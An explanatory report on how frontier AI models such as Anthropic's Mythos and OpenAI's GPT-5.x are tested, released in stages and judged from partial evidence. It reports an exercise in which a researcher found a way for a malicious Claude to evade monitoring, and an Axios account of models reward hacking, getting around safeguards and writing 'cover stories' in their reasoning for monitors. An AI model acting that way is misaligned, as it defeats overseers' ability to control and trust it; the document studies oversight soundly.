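An order might not have worked sooner. The rules apply to models placed on the EU market, and Anthropic could have argued that a model available only to American partners had not been placed there. That argument is weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with more safeguards, and the Code generally treats versions with fewer safeguards as part of the same model when assessing its risks. A European order might also have required Anthropic to share something that American export controls prohibited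 it from sharing.

### Objections about burden and secrecy

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Code does create uncertainty, since a company can't be sure that the access it gives evaluators is "appropriate" until the AI Office has reviewed it. But companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way, which may be even less predictable. The Commission also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully complied as acting in good faith.

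The drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow it. In their statement on the final text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to make it easier for developers to show that a model is not among the most advanced.

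The objection about cost is weaker for the leading developers, because they already do much of this work voluntarily. The Code also reduces repeated work by letting a company refer to documents it has already sent and cover several models in one report when their risk assessments are closely linked.

Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because a Model Report can contain a company's research plans and the weaknesses of its safeguards, which would be useful to competitors and attackers. EU law requires officials to protect confidential information, and developers can send the report through a secure channel. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details should stay confidential, but point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and hired security testers under controlled terms.

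Those protections work less well if the Commission tells a company to switch off its logs. The company might then be unable to tell whether someone had misused a version of the model without safeguards or stolen a tester's login. But full logs would let the company see which tests a regulator runs and train its next model to pass them. As a reasonable compromise, the Commission could keep its own secure logs and examine them if it suspects a leak.

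The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, but only where a summary is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and companies can remove commercially sensitive information. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the requirement, noting that several companies had published no safety framework. California's transparency report is less detailed than the EU's Model Report, but large developers have to publish it for every new frontier model.

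## How staged release changes who can test

Most of these deadlines depend on a model's release, but a model can have several releases. In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to selected users, or gives everyone a weaker version, and widens access later. Each stage changes who can test the model and what they can find out.

### From smaller versions to internal use only

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions. The model wrote unusually fluent text, and OpenAI worried that people would use the larger versions for spam and fake news. It released the next two sizes in May and August, and in November it released the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Meanwhile it shared larger versions with selected research groups and looked for misuse of the smaller ones, but by November it had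 found no strong evidence of misuse.

When a developer releases smaller versions of a model before larger ones, anyone can test each version once it is public, and the developer can learn from the weaker versions before releasing stronger ones. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi called GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thought the caution had been reasonable, because OpenAI did not know what it had. OpenAI could not undo any of these releases, since it published the weights and nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

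A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw access later. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its servers in 2020 and at first gave access only to people it invited from a waiting list. Starting with a small group of invited users lets a developer watch closely how people use the model.

A developer can also open a model to members of a profession after checking who they are. Vetted security specialists or biologists can then do work that the safeguards would block for anyone else. Alternatively, the developer can limit access to named partners, which it usually chooses because an attack on their systems would hurt many people. The most restrictive option is internal use only. The company gets the model's help with its own research and avoids misuse by customers, but it still has to control the model and protect the weights from theft.

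### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: the bank JPMorganChase, the non-profit Linux Foundation and nine technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* also lists the Pentagon as a member.

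The partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and simulate attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, but provided the model only for defensive security. The partners' work did not include studying whether the model deceives its users or manipulates people.

Anthropic's staff used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that checking, disclosing and patching the flaws had become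 the bottleneck.

Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. That report is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's September announcement of ENISA's access to Mythos 5, which followed months of negotiation. One possible explanation is that new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model, so an organisation could be a member without having access.

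### What partners could publish

At first, partners could not share their findings with outsiders. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, but that partners had asked for confidentiality and Anthropic had included it in the agreements they signed. This is plausible, because a bank would not want to reveal flaws in its systems before fixing them.

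Anthropic relaxed the terms in May. Partners could now share findings, tools and code with security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the media, according to Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos*. They could also disclose that they were taking part. Until then, the public seems to have heard about the partners' experience mostly through Anthropic, whose launch announcement included comments from them.

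### How Anthropic distributed the later models

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers (separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests) covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which doesn't have the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards.

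US export controls interrupted access to both products three days later. After the models returned, Anthropic let more people benefit from Mythos 5 without giving them direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background. A customer gets a list of flaws or suggested repairs but can't ask the model to write an attack.

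This protects more defenders, but it hardly lets them test the model. A researcher with such a product could plant 100 known flaws in some code and count how many the scan finds, but couldn't find out whether the model would exploit them.

Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first, and Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test it before release, as Ticong reported. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers of access, which security teams can apply for, and began moving Glasswing members into one of them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security specialists and life scientists can now get its newest Mythos model through verification programmes. Organisations no longer have to wait for an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

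### OpenAI's vetted users

OpenAI started by having users apply for access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to TestingCatalog (2026). Individuals apply through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff.

On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Glasswing had about 50 member organisations at the time.

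OpenAI said that, under the programme, its classifiers refuse fewer requests from approved users to allow authorised security work, but that it still restricts requests that could enable real harm. Vetted users therefore test a configuration somewhere between the public product and a version without safeguards. They can learn a lot about how well the model repairs software, but not how well the ordinary filters would stop a criminal. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government institutes, which could examine both its abilities and its safeguards.

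Part of the difference between the two companies probably came from their models. OpenAI also became more restrictive when it had a model it considered critically dangerous for cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra. It planned a broad release but limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Three models and their dates

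The table compares three models from 2026. The dates for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's announcement and system card. The dates for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) for the limited release and Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* (2026) for the general release. For GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and that paying customers would get it "in the coming days".

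| Step | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known internal use | 24 February | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI was assessing its risks by mid-August |
| First outside test | Unknown; many partners had used it for several weeks by 7 April | Unknown; METR published its results on 26 June | Unknown |
| Limited release | 7 April | 26 June | 3 September |
| System card | 7 April | 26 June, for the preview | By 5 September |
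| General release | None; Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, followed on 9 June | 9 July | Exact date unknown; planned for within days of 3 September |

The first outside test is the least documented step in a staged release. Developers publish launch dates because customers need them, but no one outside needs to know when a tester first got access. Readers therefore often can't tell how long testing lasted or how much time the developer had to act on the results.

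When a release is staged, "pre-release" can mean before the limited release or before the general release. An evaluator who had received GPT-5.6 Sol on Monday 22 June would have had four weekdays to test it before the limited release and 13 before the general release. OpenAI could truthfully have described either period as time for pre-release testing. Both are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests, but counting to the general release makes the testing time look much more adequate.

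The British institute's work on Mythos Preview is also hard to classify. MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) reports that the institute published its results on 13 April, six days after the limited release. Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete the institute's simulated cyberattack. When the results came out, partners were already using the model, but the public had no access to it and would wait another eight weeks for its successor. The results came too late to affect the choice of first partners but early enough to inform the work on Fable 5.

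An evaluator can avoid this confusion by giving the dates of its tests next to the date of each release. Which release is counted also matters for rules such as the American executive order, under which it is too late for the government to get early access to a model once partners have it.

### What developers learn from a limited release

A limited release can reveal problems that testers miss. A red-teamer who spends all day trying to break the filters will not notice how often they block ordinary work. OpenAI wanted to know whether the safeguards would get in the way of people doing legitimate work. For example, some of GPT-5.6 Sol's filters pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and a security specialist might look suspicious while repairing a system.

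OpenAI had already spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and human red-teaming continued during the preview. But 13 days is a short time to collect complaints, adjust the filters and check that the changes haven't created new weaknesses.

Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview also supports gradual release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only after its 24-hour alignment review, while staff were using it under monitoring. Long tasks on networked computers are hard to reproduce in a day. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on a single test before deployment and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

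Anthropic had two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 to build better safeguards, which it had planned to try first on a less dangerous Opus model. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults, without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The UK institute, however, made progress towards one in what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window", so a bug bounty evidently doesn't replace testing by specialists.

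Restricting access to a model can also delay the search for weaknesses in its safeguards. While only partners had Mythos Preview, Anthropic continued its bug bounty but ran it on generally available models because the release was so unusual. During that time, fewer people were able to attack the new model's safeguards, and fewer of those with access were trying to.

### Who is left out

Anthropic chose partners for reasons that excluded many useful testers. A university researcher who studies whether safety tests are reliable usually doesn't maintain software that 100 million people depend on, and a critic of the company might have no software to protect. In June, Anthropic listed "safety testers" among the groups it would prioritise in later expansions, which suggests it knew it had admitted too few.

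Smaller countries had a similar problem. The 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries, so many countries probably had no organisation that could examine the model. They still benefited when a partner repaired software their citizens use, but their governments could not check how a model like this might be used against their own unusual or outdated systems. They had to rely on what Anthropic, its partners and the British institute chose to publish.

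The rules for choosing partners were often unclear too. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, complained in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target." The Federation of American Scientists points out that the US government's scheme has no public criteria for trusted partners.

Cost is another obstacle, even for researchers who get access. After the free credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At 32 million tokens per attempt, the limit METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 60 attempts would cost between $48,000 and $240,000, depending on the share of output tokens. Mythos 5.2 starts at about a third of that price, which is still a lot for a university department.

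Researchers without access to Mythos 5.2 can learn something about it from Fable 5.2, the public version. Anthropic says the two are the same underlying model. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. Fable is therefore a good substitute for studying general ability, and probably many kinds of misbehaviour, but a poor one for studying hacking or biology, where the safeguards intervene. With Fable 5, Opus 4.8 could answer instead, and a researcher who missed the notice saying so would be testing the wrong model.

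### Testimony from partners

If only partners can use a model, they provide much of the early public evidence about it. Many Glasswing partners had a commercial interest in its success. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Mythos Preview through their cloud services, and Amazon and Google are also major investors in Anthropic.

Anthropic's customers were similarly positive about Fable 5. The payments company Stripe reported that the model changed a 50-million-line codebase in one day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic also published a selection of comments from customers with early access. The comments may be honest, and Stripe is well placed to judge its own code, but a company with a bad experience may say nothing, and the developer is unlikely to include a bad review in its announcement.

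Outsiders could try Fable 5 on launch day, but they needed another way to check what Anthropic and its partners claimed about Mythos Preview. For the repaired flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, programmers can examine the old code and the repair. For flaws not yet repaired, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are codes calculated from the details of each flaw. Once Anthropic reveals those details, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. Until then, the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

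These methods work for checking claims about what the model can find, but not claims about its safety, such as how often it breaks rules during long tasks. Only someone with access to the model or its records can check those, and the partners had access for a different purpose.

### Models that never launch

A developer can also stop at the first stage. In August 2026, Anthropic's regular risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The report called it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release the model, and told Axios that it routinely trains such exploratory models. The company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests could no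 longer measure the improvement.

AI companies may keep more of their models internal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

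Tests tied to launch miss models that are never released, because there is no launch date to set a deadline. The American early-access period never begins, no European Model Report falls due, and the developer has no commercial reason to hurry an evaluator's work. Outsiders may not even know the model exists. Such models can still do harm, and Mills attributes the Hugging Face break-in to unreleased models.

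METR argued that powerful AI is more like a dangerous pathogen than a car. A laboratory needs strong security for a pathogen long before anyone uses the research outside. Testing before launch, which METR compared to crash-testing a car, makes sense when a product mainly endangers its buyers. A developer can switch off public access to a model or stop its staff from using it, but thieves can still take the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

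### Assessing the company at regular intervals

METR proposes instead to assess developers on a regular schedule, regardless of what they are launching. It designed its pilot Frontier Risk Report this way and wants periodic outside assessment of internal AI use throughout the industry. Evaluators would examine the strongest models inside each company, the permissions staff give those models, and the systems that monitor them.

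An exercise at Anthropic shows why testing the company's systems matters as much as testing the model. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks there looking for ways a malicious Claude could escape notice. He found that changing one software setting made the model's traffic appear to come from somewhere else, so Anthropic's monitoring was much less likely to examine it. Anthropic fixed this within a day. Testing the model alone could not have found the fault, because it was in the monitoring.

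Rein also wrote 16 attack strategies that would work and 16 that would not. Anthropic's best internal models barely did better than chance at telling them apart. An assessment of the monitoring alone might have exaggerated the immediate danger.

California already requires summaries of risk from internal use, and the EU requires notification before a model is finished. 80,000 Hours therefore overstates the gap in the law when it argues that such assessments are needed partly because American and European transparency laws cover models only once they go on sale. But developers mostly meet the existing requirements with documents they write about themselves.

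Regular assessments also leave gaps. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 discussed no model stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, and staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. If assessments take place every six months, a model that staff start using the day after one ends could go almost six months without outside review. More frequent assessments would reduce the delay but take more of the developer's and evaluators' time.

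METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. To cover the worst cases, a developer could bring in outside evaluators for a short test whenever a new model seemed much stronger than the last one they had examined. The next regular assessment would look at what the model had done since. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview came at about the right time, but a review like this without outsiders depends on the company's own judgement.

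Participation would still be voluntary unless a law required it, and a company that isn't selling a model has less to gain from outside approval. The simplest legal change might be to add an independent assessment to the summaries that large developers already send to California, usually every quarter. Regulators could then find out whether an outside evaluator agreed with the developer without waiting for a launch.

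## How partial information shapes judgements of readiness

Regulators can demand documents, but most other people have to rely on public evidence to judge whether a model is ready for release. That evidence comes out in pieces over weeks or months, and the developer controls most of the early ones, as the dates for Claude Mythos Preview show.

| Evidence | Who chooses what it contains | Mythos Preview, 2026 |
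|---|---|---|
| Leaks and teasers | The developer, or nobody | 26 March |
| Launch announcement and headline scores | The developer | 7 April |
| System card | The developer, including how it describes outside tests | 7 April, with corrections on 8 April |
| Short evaluator summaries | The evaluator, sometimes with the developer's approval | 13 April |
| Independent tests after general release | Anyone with access | From 9 June, on its public successor, Fable 5 |

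Even the system card was not final on launch day. On 8 April, Anthropic removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had misattributed to Mythos Preview. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report.

### Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview

The public first heard of the model by accident, when Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about it in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. Anthropic confirmed that early customers were testing the model and called it "a step change" in AI performance. For the next 12 days, outsiders had little information about the model beyond the draft and Anthropic's description.

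On 7 April, Anthropic's own security researchers published the technical evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In an earlier test on flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 had written working exploits (code that turns a flaw into an attack) only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test, Mythos Preview wrote 181. The researchers also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got no further than the third step, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

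Carlini and colleagues qualified some of their most flattering numbers. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost less than $50, but they pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. All thousand runs together cost just under $20,000.

Readers could not check most of the claims because Anthropic withheld the details of flaws that were still unpatched, which were more than 99% of the total. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify. The claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws also depended on extrapolation. Expert contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. If that rate held for the remaining reports, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws. But Anthropic sent its most severe findings for human review first, so the 198 were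 probably not a random sample.

*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, complained that the 244-page system card gave no count of zero-day flaws. The number in most news reports came from the launch posts.

### The sceptics' replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, replied the next day in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that the tests were easier than real attacks because sandboxing was off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. The first point fits some of the published tests, but Carlini and colleagues also described a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped two layers of sandboxing.

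The evidence about open-weight models came from AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described giving eight small or cheap models the function that contained one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight found the flaw, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort concluded that the system around a model, which is what AISLE sells, matters more than the model itself.

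This task was much easier than Mythos Preview's because the small models were given the relevant function and some context, while Mythos Preview had to search for the flaw. Fort said the experiment did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. After a reader asked about false alarms, Fort also gave six of the models the repaired code, three times each. Only one reported in all three runs that the flaw was gone, and three reported a flaw every time. On a large codebase, models like those three would report so many false flaws that the real ones would be hard to find.

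In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport relied on a single benchmark. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, a difference he called solid incremental progress. The Firefox test compared the same two models, and its result looks like a huge leap. Both results can be right, because a benchmark with a maximum score leaves little room for a strong model to pull ahead. Even on Newport's benchmark, the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. A reader who saw only the benchmark scores would have a very different impression from one who saw only the Firefox result.

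### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first results on Claude Mythos Preview from outside Anthropic and its partners on 13 April. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, it also finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

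The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involves industrial equipment.

News outlets drew different conclusions from the same post. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* emphasised the completed attack and compared the result with what models could do two years earlier. Tom Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, compared it with Anthropic's claims and thought it was still unclear whether the model was the threat the company claimed. An early claim can set expectations that make a large improvement seem disappointing.

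The institute had also tested an early checkpoint. It later received a newer one, which completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With only ten attempts each, the improvement on the 32-step attack could be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners got the stronger version on 7 April. So the institute's first results, six days later, were for a weaker model than the one partners were already using.

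A difference between two versions of Mythos Preview also explains part of the public argument about it. Some sceptics said the model was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that this was roughly true of the early version, but not of the one Anthropic had released to partners.

### Later evidence on Mythos Preview

On 11 June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, so the results support Anthropic's claim about exploitation.

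The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving partners free use of Mythos Preview, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already scanned it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

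Anthropic was largely right about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, and the sceptics had a reasonable case about its ability to find them. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, went further than the sceptics, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. The public evidence did not settle this. His other complaint, that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing details, has held up better.

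Some of those details became public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects produced 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic and six security firms had assessed 1,752 of them and judged more than 90% (at least 1,576) to be real flaws.

Repairs were much slower. Five months into the project, only 9.8% of the findings had reached the software's maintainers, and Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, according to the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic had promised to reveal the details behind its published hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw, so a delay in reporting also delays the public's chance to check the claim.

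### GPT-5 in August 2025

The public was more disappointed with GPT-5 than the measurements justified. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the model at its launch to a PhD-level expert in any subject. But some people who followed METR's measurements closely had predicted that GPT-5 would fall below the long-term trend.

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3, and OpenAI published the estimate in the system card on launch day. METR had found earlier that year that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. OpenAI released GPT-5 a little under four months after o3, so the trend predicted an increase of about 44%, to 2 hours 10 minutes, almost exactly what METR estimated.

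The estimate for GPT-5 had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, which includes o3's figure. But METR used similar tasks for both models, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than the interval suggests. METR had also identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed and that METR was confident the model was unable to do.

Many ChatGPT users were unhappy with GPT-5, and within days OpenAI let paying customers go back to GPT-4o. METR had tested gpt-5-thinking, but ChatGPT used a router that sent each question either to that model or to a faster, weaker one, so these users may not have been using the model METR tested. They were also judging things like tone and speed, which METR did not measure.

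Users can be wrong even about whether an AI tool makes them faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025, but believed the tools had made them faster. This is a reason to be cautious about the impressions of enthusiastic customers as well as disappointed ones.

Neither the excitement nor the disappointment was strong evidence about safety. OpenAI applied its safeguards for High biological and chemical capability to gpt-5-thinking as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. METR thought the model was unlikely to pose the dangers METR had assessed. It added that if it had found a serious risk from internal use or theft of the weights, the best time to act would have been before it got access.

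Later evidence supported METR's reading. In November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, too, to be an on-trend, low-risk improvement.

There seems to be little direct research on how experts, forecasters or the public change their minds after reading a system card. The reactions to these two models are a poor substitute, because they come from people who felt strongly enough to publish an opinion or complain. A proper study would give some people the card and others the outside evaluator's report, and ask everyone to estimate the probability of a particular danger before and after reading.

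### What silence can mean

When no outside evaluator has published a report on a model, the reason may be that none has tested it, though a reader might assume that nobody found a problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model some time after release, or not at all, because its capacity is limited.

An outside evaluator's report may also come out after the model's release. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but METR's entry for it in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is dated 4 April. The report was not available on launch day, even though METR had done most of its work in a single week and with Anthropic's cooperation.

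An evaluator may lack permission to speak, or may have finished its tests without reaching a conclusion, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6.

Developers could remove much of this ambiguity with little effort. In the system card, they could list every outside group that had access before release and state whether each had finished, whether it had reached a conclusion and whether it was free to publish. Readers would then know how to interpret a group's silence.

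### The Axios report of November 2026

Sometimes the public learns about a model only from people inside the company. On 24 November 2026, for example, Mills reported in Axios that employees doubted the strongest internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI could be safely released. The sources said rapid advances had made these models very hard, and perhaps impossible, to control during internal testing.

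According to the article, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safeguards. The article also says that some of the most advanced models have hidden their reasoning, or written a "cover story" in their chain of thought to satisfy the people monitoring them. Insiders disagreed about whether researchers could solve these problems. Employees told Axios that they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

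Both companies replied that they might slow down. Anthropic added that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. In the responses Axios quoted, neither company disputed the employees' account or gave a test result.

An outsider can reasonably conclude that employees at both companies have serious doubts, and that these doubts are not limited to one or two people. Many of these employees probably own shares that could lose value if a launch were delayed, which makes their concern more credible. The break-in at Hugging Face is public evidence that at least some unreleased models have been hard to contain.

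The report does not show how common the doubts are. Both companies have thousands of employees, worried staff are more likely to talk to a journalist, and some of the sources on the debate were outside the companies. The report also omits the models' names, a description of the tests and how often anything went wrong. "Safely released" could mean released to everyone with today's filters, or released to anyone at all. An outsider who knows how dangerous a model is before its safeguards are ready still knows little about the product a company might sell six months later.

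If the claim about cover stories is right, a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence than before, so readers should give less weight to any future system card that relies mainly on reading the model's reasoning.

### How much a passed test should change a reader's mind

An example with invented numbers shows why the quality of a test matters. Suppose that 10% of new models have a serious hazard, and that a short test passes 95% of safe models but also 60% of hazardous ones. Out of 1,000 models, 855 of the 900 safe models and 60 of the 100 hazardous ones pass. A model that has passed therefore has a 60 in 915 chance of being hazardous, or about 6.6%.

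A deeper test that misses 20% of hazards would let 20 hazardous models through instead of 60. The chance that a model that passes is hazardous would then be 20 in 875, or about 2.3%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and a pass multiplies them by the ratio

P(pass | hazardous) / P(pass | safe).

The ratio of hazardous models' pass rate to safe models' pass rate is 0.6/0.95, or 0.63, for the short test and 0.2/0.95, or 0.21, for the deeper one. If hazardous models could recognise the test and pass it as often as safe ones, the ratio would be 1 and a pass would leave the probability that a model is hazardous at 10%.

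A failure is much more informative than a pass. A model that fails the short test has a 40 in 85 chance (47%) of being hazardous.

Suppose the developer has a test done and publishes nothing. If its decision had nothing to do with the result, the chance that the model is hazardous would stay at 10%. More realistically, a developer might publish 80% of passes and 40% of failures. Of the 1,000 models that took the short test, 234 would then have no published result, and 36 of those, or about 15%, would be hazardous.

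Outsiders often don't know whether a model was tested. If only half of the models were, the silent group would also include 500 untested models, and the chance would be about 11%. Silence changes the figure less than a published result does because the silent group includes hidden failures, hidden passes and untested models.

When a developer chooses which results to publish, the published ones also become weaker evidence. For example, if a developer ran two independent short tests and reported a pass when the model passed either one, a hazardous model would get a reported pass 84% of the time, and a model with a reported pass would have an 8.6% chance of being hazardous. If the developer reported both results and both were passes, that chance would be 4.2%. In practice, the second test would probably help less, because two short tests are likely to miss some of the same hazards.

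Two people can also interpret the same test result correctly but disagree about whether the model is ready, because they started with different estimates. Someone who doubled their initial estimate to 20% after reading the Axios report would lower it to 13.6% if the model passed the short test, and to 5% if it passed the deeper one.

### Questions to ask about a system card

Nobody knows what share of problems a pre-release test misses, but a reader can make a rough estimate from how the evaluator worked. If a system card leaves out details about that work, it is safer to assume that the test could have missed more.

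- Which version did the evaluator test? The UK institute's first results for Mythos Preview understated the version that partners already had.
- How many working days did the evaluator have with a working model, and did they end before the limited release or only before the general one?
- Which safeguards were on?
- What information did the developer supply, and which parts of it did the evaluator check?
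- Who paid, and did the evaluator get anything else from the developer, such as free use of its models?
- Who could edit or block the report, and did that power cover conclusions or only confidential details?
- What did the developer change after the test, and did anyone repeat the tests that the change could affect?
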